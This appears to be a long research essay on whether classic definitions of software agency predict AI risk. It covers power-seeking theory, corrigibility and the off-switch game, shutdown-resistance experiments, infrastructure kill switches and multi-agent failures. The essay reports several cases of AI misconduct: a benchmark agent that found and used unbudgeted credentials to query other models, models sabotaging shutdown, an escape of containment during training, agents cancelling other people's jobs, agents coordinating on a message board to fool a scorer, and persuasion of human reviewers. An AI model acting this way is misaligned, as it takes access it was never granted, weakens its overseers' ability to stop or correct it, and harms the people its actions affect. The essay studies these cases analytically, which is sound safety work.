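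His results are also closer to those of Turner and colleagues than they first appear. In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for a later one, and she will probably wait, much as the traveller will probably take the train. In both models, agents tend to keep their options open. Neither model shows how often gathering resources is a good way to do that, because it depends on the agent's situation.

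In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but argues that this does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

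Much of Thorstad's paper is about the catastrophic claim, but an agent can acquire resources without causing a catastrophe, for example by taking one password that its task did not grant. Still, two of his objections to the theorem also apply to this smaller claim about resource acquisition.

In one thought experiment, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a vast network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. According to the theorem, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland. If agents really would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if they would not, because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

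The same problem arises in the traveller's case. If town A has three bus stops and the model counts each as a separate outcome, the probability that the best outcome is on the train line falls from 3/4 to 1/2, although nothing important has changed. It would be sensible to count only differences that matter to the agent, but this requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to work without this knowledge.

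Thorstad's other objection is that rearranging an agent's values does not show how it is likely to behave. For example, he values helping an old woman across the street far more than robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it would not make him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

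The objection is right that we cannot use the theorem to predict what a trained system will do. But training may go wrong in a particular direction, because developers who reward success without noticing how an agent achieved it reinforce whatever methods work, including taking access that nobody granted. An agent could then develop harmful tendencies without any unlucky rearrangement of its values.

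Thorstad is more optimistic about training, partly because language models understand instructions better than older systems did. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about behaviour during a difficult task, as the July incident showed.

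### Agents that found extra computing power

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that experiments described as tests of power-seeking often measure proxies instead, such as refusing to shut down or winning by illegitimate means. In one experiment, agents playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially if the researchers had told them they could not win by normal play. This cheating is relevant to goal persistence, but the agents did not gain money or computing power.

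*RSIGym* (2026) records a clearer case in an environment for testing whether AI agents can improve AI systems. In one run, the agent, Anthropic's model Opus 5, had a budget for services such as training and evaluation. But the researchers billed the agent's own model usage separately, and the credentials for that usage were in the software container where the agent worked.

Soon after starting, the agent listed its environment variables (settings that programs can read) and found the credentials. It wrote scripts to check its remaining balance before and after each request, and sent requests to about 14 models. The balance did not change, which confirmed that the requests were not charged to its budget. The requests also bypassed a rule that the agent could use only Opus 5 as a "teacher", a model whose output helps to train another. A separate monitoring agent reported the requests, and the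 researchers stopped the run. By then the agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06.

The amount was trivial, but the agent had gained more computing power than it was granted. All four additions to the classic criteria were probably present. The agent could devise its own methods, it had a long project ahead of it, more computing power could have helped, and the credentials were within reach. But it had not yet submitted a system, so it is unclear what it would have done with the extra models. It may have been following a plan to get around the budget, or it may have had a habit of trying any credentials it found.

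Experiments can help to show whether an agent takes extra resources as a means to its goal or out of habit. The benchmark *Instrumental Choices* (2026) varies eight conditions across its tasks, including whether anyone is monitoring the agent, how clear its instructions are, what it has permission to do, how useful the suspect behaviour would be, and whether the honest route to finishing the task is blocked. If the agent takes extra resources as a means to its goal, it should do so less often when they stop being useful and more often when the honest route is blocked. A habit should respond less to these changes.

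The benchmark takes 168 samples from each model, which is enough to detect common behaviour but could miss something that happens in one run in a hundred.

RSIGym also provides some evidence of restraint, in addition to GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test of blocked tasks. The monitoring agent followed every active run, and the account of budget hacking describes it in only one run. The researchers excluded that run from their results, which makes sense for measuring research ability but means the reported scores don't reflect the behaviour.

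Telescript's designers would probably have recognised the flaw in this set-up. Their agents had one allowance for computation, whereas the Opus 5 agent had access to two accounts and a limit on only one. Charging both accounts to the same budget and checking every request against the list of permitted models would have closed this route. Designers will find it harder to close routes they don't know about, and an agent that writes its own scripts may find one before they do.

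## Whether classic autonomy conflicts with being stopped by people

The Opus 5 agent that found uncharged credentials worked without direct human intervention, as the classic definition of autonomy requires, but the researchers could still stop its run. Whether autonomy is always compatible with being stopped depends on what "without direct intervention" means and how much control an agent has over its own actions.

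### Three readings of "without direct intervention"

Suppose an agent sorts someone's mail overnight. The phrase could mean that the owner *need not* intervene, because the agent can manage alone; that the owner *does not* intervene, because they are asleep; or that the owner *cannot* intervene, even if they wake up and find the agent deleting messages.

Jennings and colleagues come closest to the first reading, since they require only that a system "be able to act" without direct intervention. A system keeps that ability even when someone is ready to switch it off. The 1995 wording, in which agents "operate" without intervention, is closer to the second reading. That description is temporarily false when the owner intervenes, but it doesn't require that the owner be unable to intervene.

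Only the third reading conflicts with people being able to stop the agent, and neither text supports that reading. A mail agent with a working off switch is autonomous in the classic sense. At the highest level of some recent autonomy scales, however, people have stepped back from the system and also lost control of it.

The second reading still matters for safety. An owner who never intervenes may stop watching, and then nobody will notice if the agent needs stopping. But this doesn't always happen. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than newcomers did.

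### Agents that may refuse a request

Under the second half of the classic criterion, agents have some control over their actions and internal state. Jennings and colleagues explain this by comparing agents with objects, the building blocks of much ordinary software. An object stores data and offers methods, which are operations that other parts of the program can call. It can keep its data private, but its methods run whenever they are called. An agent instead receives a request and decides whether to comply.

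If "stop" is just another request, an agent with this kind of control may refuse it, which is a more serious problem than the phrase about intervention.

Jennings and colleagues allow refusal for a narrower reason, though. When different organisations build the agents in a system, nobody can assume the agents share a goal. An airline's agent should not sell a seat for a dollar just because a traveller's agent asks it to. The passage is about requests between agents, not an owner's order to stop. Refusal can also make an agent safer. The hesitant agent in the July incident should have refused when another agent told it to go ahead.

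Jennings and colleagues note that a programmer can make an object more autonomous by building a decision into its method. A developer should also be able to do the reverse, by letting an agent decide whether to carry out each request except "stop", which would be an ordinary method that runs whenever the owner calls it. The agent would still control most of its actions, and the 1995 definition requires only "some kind of control".

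Franklin and Graesser go further and treat autonomy as compatible with complete obedience. Their example is an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. It first consults George and then does what he said, and they count both steps as autonomous because both serve the agent's own agenda. If George tells it to stop, stopping serves that agenda too. They thought such an agent "quite useless", but it looks more useful now that George could ask a language-model agent to build a website and leave the details to it.

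Even this agent could be hard to stop. It consults George before acting, so if he changes his mind halfway through a long task, his order may have no effect until the agent next consults him. George also has to be able to reach the agent. Franklin and Graesser's remark that mobile agents on the internet "may be beyond calling back" is about where a program is, not whether it would obey. Even a perfectly obedient agent will carry on if the order never arrives. Telescript's permits limited each agent's lifetime, so even an agent nobody could reach would eventually stop.

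### Corrigibility and safe interruptibility

Researchers have tried to specify what willingness to stop would involve. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They expected rational agents to resist by default. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what they wanted from an agent with a shutdown button:

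- it shuts down safely when someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button;
- it has no incentive to cause someone to press it; and
- it passes the shutdown behaviour on to any new subsystems it creates and to modified versions of itself.

None of the proposals examined was shown to meet all of these requirements. One approach compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. If finishing a report is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, the agent has a reason to block the shutdown button. A compensation of 10 removes that reason, but the amount has to be exact. With a compensation of 8, the agent still gains by blocking the button, and with 12 it gains by getting someone to press it. Even with the right amount, the agent is only indifferent to being shut down, so it has no reason to repair a button that has stopped working.

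Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied the narrower problem of how to interrupt a learning system repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the boxes outside more important.

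Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so that it does not count as part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. The method called Q-learning estimates the value of a situation from the best action available there. Being outside is then worth 1, because carrying the box is the best action, even if interruptions often make the robot do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimate to 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

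One of those conditions is that the robot must keep exploring, so pressing the button must sometimes fail to interrupt it during learning. The chance that the button works must rise towards 100 per cent as learning continues. This is reasonable for a robot in a simulation, but few people would want such a button on a machine that could hurt them.

According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to rewards, are not safely interruptible by default either. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models, so the problem matters in practice. Discarding the interrupted runs isn't enough to avoid it, because doing so is also likely to bias what the system learns, as Orseau and Armstrong warn.

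### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone, because it is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The machine can bypass the switch and act, shut itself down, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is deleting some old customer records. The machine thinks this is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.7, and −10 with probability 0.3 because someone still needs them. Its options are worth:

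- acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- shutting down: 0
- deferring to a person who knows the value: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is best because the person blocks the deletion only when it would do harm. The machine therefore gains 3 by keeping the switch, and keeps it to serve its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

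The result holds only if the person's decision carries information. If the person tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth only half of 4, or 2, and the machine would do better to bypass the switch.

Real people are somewhere in between. Let p be the machine's probability that the action is good, and e the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whichever way the truth lies. Deferring is then worth 10 × (p − e) and acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1), so when p is at least one half, the machine should defer only if

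e < 1 − p.

The person must be wrong less often than the machine estimates it would be if it simply acted. In the example, the person can be wrong up to 30 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens as the machine becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to someone who never errs | Deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time | Best choice if the person errs 5% of the time |
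|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 6.5 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | Act |

A machine that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, and it loses by deferring to anyone else. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in an extended version of the game. If the person is not fully rational, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

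A machine would sometimes be right to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is a machine that wrongly treats a competent adult like the toddler. Suppose an action gains 10 if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad, and the true probability that it is good is 0.7. A machine that estimates the probability at 0.99 will act and gain 4 on average, when deferring to a person who errs 5 per cent of the time would have gained 6.5. The machine's overconfidence removes its reason to let the person correct the mistake.

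Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, formalizes this objection with cases in which programmers' errors in specifying what the machine should value remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The game also assumes that the machine's goal is to serve the person. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may not have that goal, and if it doesn't, the person's wish to stop it is only an obstacle.

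### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025, the AI safety company Palisade Research tested whether language models accept being shut down. It gave them a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their machine would shut down if they asked for the next one. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that some models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted the shutdown. The highest reported rate of sabotaging the shutdown mechanism was 97 per cent of cases, according to *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (Barry, 2025), a summary of press coverage.

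Critics replied that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and no clear way to rank them. A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test and varied the instructions, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

| What the team told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
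| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The team counted a run as a failure even if the model only paused to save its answers, so the 7 per cent in the first row does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent. When the team ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times on each of the last three versions, both models always complied.

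Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it sometimes misinterpreted the situation. In the version with the simple warning, 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

These results are strong evidence against a fixed drive to survive, because a model with that drive should have resisted shutdown when it expected a newer model to replace it. They fit goal persistence much better, since the models resisted when a shutdown would leave the task unfinished and complied when the task was done. One of the Palisade researchers agrees that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task.

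That is only partly reassuring. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reported that Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but "often" did not eliminate it. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own test and confirmed that it worked less well than the team's. If small changes in wording matter this much, an operator can't be sure of having found the right wording. Palisade also points out that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions.

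In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers looked at earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), they found that the prompts had often stressed the importance of achieving the original goal. Without that emphasis, the risk of scheming fell to almost nothing, and companies' real prompts almost never contain it. But an agent may also learn from training to treat its task as very important, even if the prompt doesn't say so.

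In a University of California study, also covered by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew those models existed. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would be a problem for the off-switch game, which covers only the machine's own switch. Agents in *SurvAIval* also protected ordinary tools. Testing only whether an agent accepts its own shutdown would miss this behaviour.

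### Whether the off switch belongs to the agent or its infrastructure

In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the chance that pressing the stop button works is a property of the agent, not of its environment. OpenAI has recently relied more on infrastructure for safety. Its reason, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), is that alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm during research.

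That judgement comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which also describes a central system for stopping research jobs. In *Control Room*, OpenAI promises that this system will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the halt works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. A model produces output only when the job sends a request to OpenAI's servers to run it. At the next request, the servers check whether the job still has permission and reject the request if it doesn't. The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to remove this delay.

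A language-model agent may control which command it issues next, but it can't issue any command unless the servers run the model. Whoever controls the servers can therefore stop the agent without its cooperation, even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't include a way to stop it.

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. This changes the payoff for disabling the switch in the off-switch game. In the original version, a machine that disables its switch is free to act, which is worth 9.8 to the machine that is 99 per cent sure. If disabling the switch shuts the machine down instead, the payoff is 0, and even a very confident machine has no reason to try.

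The machine could still gain by keeping people from noticing that they should stop it, because the 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring program decides to intervene. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

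*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) described installing a kill switch as "no technical challenge", unlike training an agent not to avoid one. The September failure suggests that installing the switch is harder than it looked. A faster switch wouldn't have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board but let the run continue.

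Software can do a lot in the 35 seconds before a halt takes effect. In 2012, Knight Capital's program lost an average of about $6 million every 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each took one action a second, they would take 350,000 actions in 35 seconds.

The halt system also covers only OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. The services OpenAI sells have separate arrangements for taking a model offline. As a model moves from research to use by staff and then by the public, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, along with monitoring and other safeguards. When staff use a model, it runs outside the sealed research environment and can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal systems. Whether the agent accepts correction therefore matters more as its access grows.

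Whether people can interrupt an agent depends on both the agent and its infrastructure. Training affects whether the agent will resist being shut off, and the infrastructure determines whether the off switch still works if it does resist. An assessment of the model alone would miss the infrastructure, as would the classic criteria, which describe the agent and not the servers it runs on.

Stopping a model's output does not stop the processes it has already started. For example, a program that an agent started on another company's computer may keep running after the model stops. The program is then in much the same position as Franklin and Graesser's mobile agent, and stopping it requires either access to that computer or a time limit set in advance.

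## Whether social ability is irrelevant to risk

Social ability may be irrelevant to risk. It is the only one of the four classic criteria with no counterpart among the properties that worry safety researchers, and the best-known lists of risky characteristics leave it out. Chatbots constantly exchange messages and are mostly harmless. Knight Capital's trading program lost hundreds of millions of dollars even though it was barely social. A single process with enough access can do damage without interacting with people or other agents.

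No researcher seems to have argued that social ability is irrelevant to risk. Several imply it by leaving social ability out of their definitions of agency, but this is weak evidence that they think it irrelevant. Chan and colleagues cite accounts of agency from psychology that include communication, then leave it off their own list without giving a reason. Bengio and colleagues include no social ability among their pillars of agency, yet they discuss persuasion and collusion between AI systems as dangers. Miehling and colleagues define agency by three conditions, none of them social, but their main argument is that interaction between simple agents can give a whole system more agency than its parts have. All three definitions can be applied to one system at a time, so they were likely to miss a property that matters mainly when systems interact.

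### What the criterion was for

In the 1990s, social ability had a fairly narrow meaning as a criterion for agency. Genesereth and Ketchpel's 1994 definition, which Mitchell and colleagues reproduce, relied on it alone, defining software agents as components that "communicate with their peers by exchanging messages" in an expressive agent language. The early languages drew on speech-act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions, such as requests and promises. According to Botti, the standards body FIPA began issuing protocols for agent communication in 1996 so that agents built by different groups could work together.

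Researchers at the British telephone company BT gave the clearest reason for caring about social ability. They held that the purpose of having many agents instead of one is cooperation, and that an agent needs social ability to cooperate. Their minimal list of attributes was autonomy, learning and cooperation, and they excluded most expert systems because those neither cooperated nor learned. Social ability was thus a test of whether a program would be useful in a team.

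The BT researchers also remarked that agents can coordinate without cooperating, which suggests that "social ability" covers several things. An agent may be able to exchange messages, coordinate its actions with other agents, or influence people. The claim that social ability is irrelevant to risk is much more plausible for exchanging messages than for the other two.

### Exchanging messages

Every language-model agent can exchange messages, so an inspector can't use this ability to tell dangerous agents from harmless ones. Groups of agents can also go wrong together without communicating.

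Suppose ten agents each send one job to one of two servers, and each server can handle five jobs. If every agent tosses its own coin to choose, about 1.2 jobs fail on average. If all ten act on the same coin toss, five jobs fail every time. Each agent picks the first server half the time in both cases, so testing the agents one by one would reveal no difference.

Something similar happens in experiments. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning sent similar agents the same way, and all of them did worse as a result. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The researchers attribute this to agents built on the same model reacting alike to the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing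 between services. With two models, Sol and Gemini, groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases.

### Coordinating with other agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of agents into three kinds, by the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

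*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Either rule works when all drivers follow it, but the two models together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

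*Conflict* happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. The report cites a test in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of 15 models, the resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases.

*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two competitors. Such collusion can be tacit, with no communication between the parties, so a criterion based on messages would not cover it.

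These categories show that groups can fail in ways that single agents don't, but not how often agents that behave well alone will behave badly in a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 consulting and software tasks, teams served business goals better than single agents did but kept less closely to the ethical standards their developers had set. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause.

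In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

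Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager split the work among eight coders. With a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, the most capable model they tried, the team's program detected 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two versions of Opus and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

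The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. A coder responsible for one module may never run the finished program on real patients. A coder that does run it, and sees it send sick people home, may treat the problem as someone else's responsibility. To measure this, another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos, all three were less common in teams, even though any of a team's nine agents might have done them.

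The table shows how much several arrangements improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column gives the share of the improvement that disappears when the comparison is limited to runs alike in testing, finding and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
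| Team with a group chat | 12 or 13 | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. The written specification worked differently, hardly changing how often agents tested the program and probably just making them more cautious within their own modules. The gain from the group chat could have been due to chance, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

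This is good evidence that responsibility got lost in the sepsis teams, but the researchers did not assign testing and fixing at random, so something else might explain why runs with more of both were safer. The explanation also worked less well for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. Every agent in the study was a version of Claude.

Agents in those teams had a common goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and have to share a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Across 77 scenarios, it compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent.

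The coordinator did better in all four settings. With Opus 5 and the computing budget, it achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for a team that could exchange messages and 7 per cent for a team that couldn't. When a team grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a measure of the group's output would reward behaviour that the jobs' owners would presumably object to.

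In the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another met the needs of 81 per cent of urgent patients and the patients they displaced, compared with about 70 per cent for agents that could. The agents without messaging could still coordinate by reading what others had written in the shared patient notes, so coordination does not require a message channel. Having a channel does not guarantee coordination either. In the group bookings, the agent that made the final purchase had nearly always been sent the crucial request, but in a third to a half of cases it bought before the message appeared in the text it was working from.

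Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured poor service, which is a milder problem than loss of control. But an urgent patient who misses an appointment can come to serious harm, even if no single agent did anything that looks dangerous.

### Influencing people

The 1995 definition mentions interaction with people only as a possibility and doesn't cover whether the agent can change what people do. The experimental evidence on this question is extensive but mixed.

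Models are very persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with 19 models. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in persuasion contests. Models can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), talking to a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on behaviour, so a test that only measures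 opinions may miss changes in what people do.

But these participants had agreed to a conversation in which the model was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved answers by 21 points. Kalla concludes that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have that conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside experiments.

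That reassurance applies much more to voters than to the people who run an AI system. Voters can ignore a chatbot's views on economic policy, but the operators' job is to read the system's output and decide what to do about it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model on a sealed computer. It cannot open a network connection, but it can recommend that an engineer open one. If its operators follow its advice, the system can reach whatever they can. Bengio and colleagues add that in a strict hierarchy, persuading the person at the top may be enough.

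None of the experiments tested this case. An engineer who knows that the system might be trying to get out is harder to persuade than a survey participant, and "please run this script" is a different kind of request from "please sign this petition". Still, a system that could persuade its reviewer would make human review less protective. Suppose a reviewer would spot 80 per cent of harmful proposals, but the system can talk the reviewer out of half of those objections. The reviewer then stops only 40 per cent, and the share of harmful proposals that get through triples from 20 to 60 per cent.

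### Whether social ability only multiplies other risks

Someone who thinks social ability is irrelevant to risk could accept all of this and reply that it only multiplies risks that arise elsewhere, so it adds no risk where there was none. On this view, persuasion is dangerous when the system has something harmful to propose. The unauthorised message board of July 2026 made the agents more effective, but they were already persistent, and they already had a reason to look for help because they had been given impossible tasks.

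Even if social ability is only a multiplier, it is still relevant to risk. Access to a bank account is also only a multiplier, since it does no harm until something goes wrong, but nobody would call it irrelevant. If working together makes agents ten times as effective at breaking into a company, an inspector needs to know whether they can work together.

Diffusion of responsibility is a more direct challenge, because it does not seem to multiply a risk that already existed. The agents in the sepsis teams had no harmful aim, and nobody was misusing them. The same model working alone was more likely to check the program and fix the problems it found. A lone agent responsible for a whole program cannot leave the check to a colleague. Hammond and colleagues catalogue only risks that would not arise in essentially the same way with a single system, and diffusion of responsibility meets that condition.

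A defender might answer that a single agent asked to write one module of a larger program would probably fail in the same way, by staying within its assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that this is often sensible, since an agent that meddles outside its task can also be dangerous. But whoever assigned the module would normally remain responsible for the rest of the program. In the nine-agent team, nobody owned the finished program, although each module had an owner. So the multiplier reply fails as a general claim about groups of agents.

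This doesn't make the 1995 criterion a good guide to danger. In the ordinary sepsis team, the agents could not send one another messages. The manager handed out tasks with instructions, and the coders worked in shared files. Dividing the work caused the trouble. Adding a group chat gave the agents more of the classic social ability and, if anything, helped a little. An inspector would learn more by asking how many agents share a task and which of them is responsible for the result than by asking whether they can communicate.

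Social organisation can also make agents safer. On average, naming a safety lead brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent, although the effect was uneven on two of the five models. In the consulting tasks, teams running on Opus 4.1 did better than the single agent when they had an independent ethics lead. Paliskara and colleagues found that a lead improved how teams of every size shared the computing budget. A lead did almost nothing for group bookings. Letting only the lead make purchases fixed 47 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, against 45 per cent for trying again. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent.

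How safe a lead agent is depends on the job it has. Like the lead of the sepsis team, the busiest coordinator on the July message board led a large group, but it directed that group towards fooling a scorer. Both groups had social ability in the 1995 sense. They differed because someone had told the sepsis team's lead to look after the patients.

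## Whether the difference between weak and strong agency matters for risk

An engineer might say that the lead of the sepsis team wanted the patients to get treatment and believed that untested code would endanger them. Mental concepts like these are part of the strong notion of agency but not the weak one. They matter to a risk assessment only if an inspector can learn something from them that the system's behaviour has not already shown.

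### The intentional stance

People explain one another in this way all the time. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of Janine, who took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. An observer attributes beliefs and desires to a system, assumes it will act rationally on them, and predicts what it will do. The method works on some machines too. Someone playing against a chess program usually does better by assuming it wants to capture their queen than by trying to trace its calculations.

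Wooldridge and Jennings turned to the intentional stance because a definition based on action alone included too much. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, an earlier version of their survey, they point out that even something as simple as a transistor would count as an agent if agents only had to act autonomously and rationally. They preferred the widely held view that an agent is something that appears to have beliefs and desires.

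But almost anything can appear to have mental states. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is coherent and fits the switch's behavior, but "it does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply. They also quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

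By that standard, whether something is an agent depends partly on how well the observer understands it. An inspector who learned exactly how an agent worked might no longer need the stance, but the agent would be no safer. McCarthy's rule is a better guide to risk because it depends on whether attributing beliefs to a system improves predictions. It often does for language-model agents, since a developer can look up every parameter of a model and still be unable to calculate by hand what it will do next.

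### The case for ignoring mental states

If an agent deletes 5,000 customer records, the company loses the same records whether the agent really had the goal of destroying them or only acted as if it did. Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness by how a system acts, and explicitly set experience and consciousness aside. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also do not require agents to have humanlike mental states. Their example is a robot that moves around a room and carries out complex tasks without humanlike beliefs about the room.

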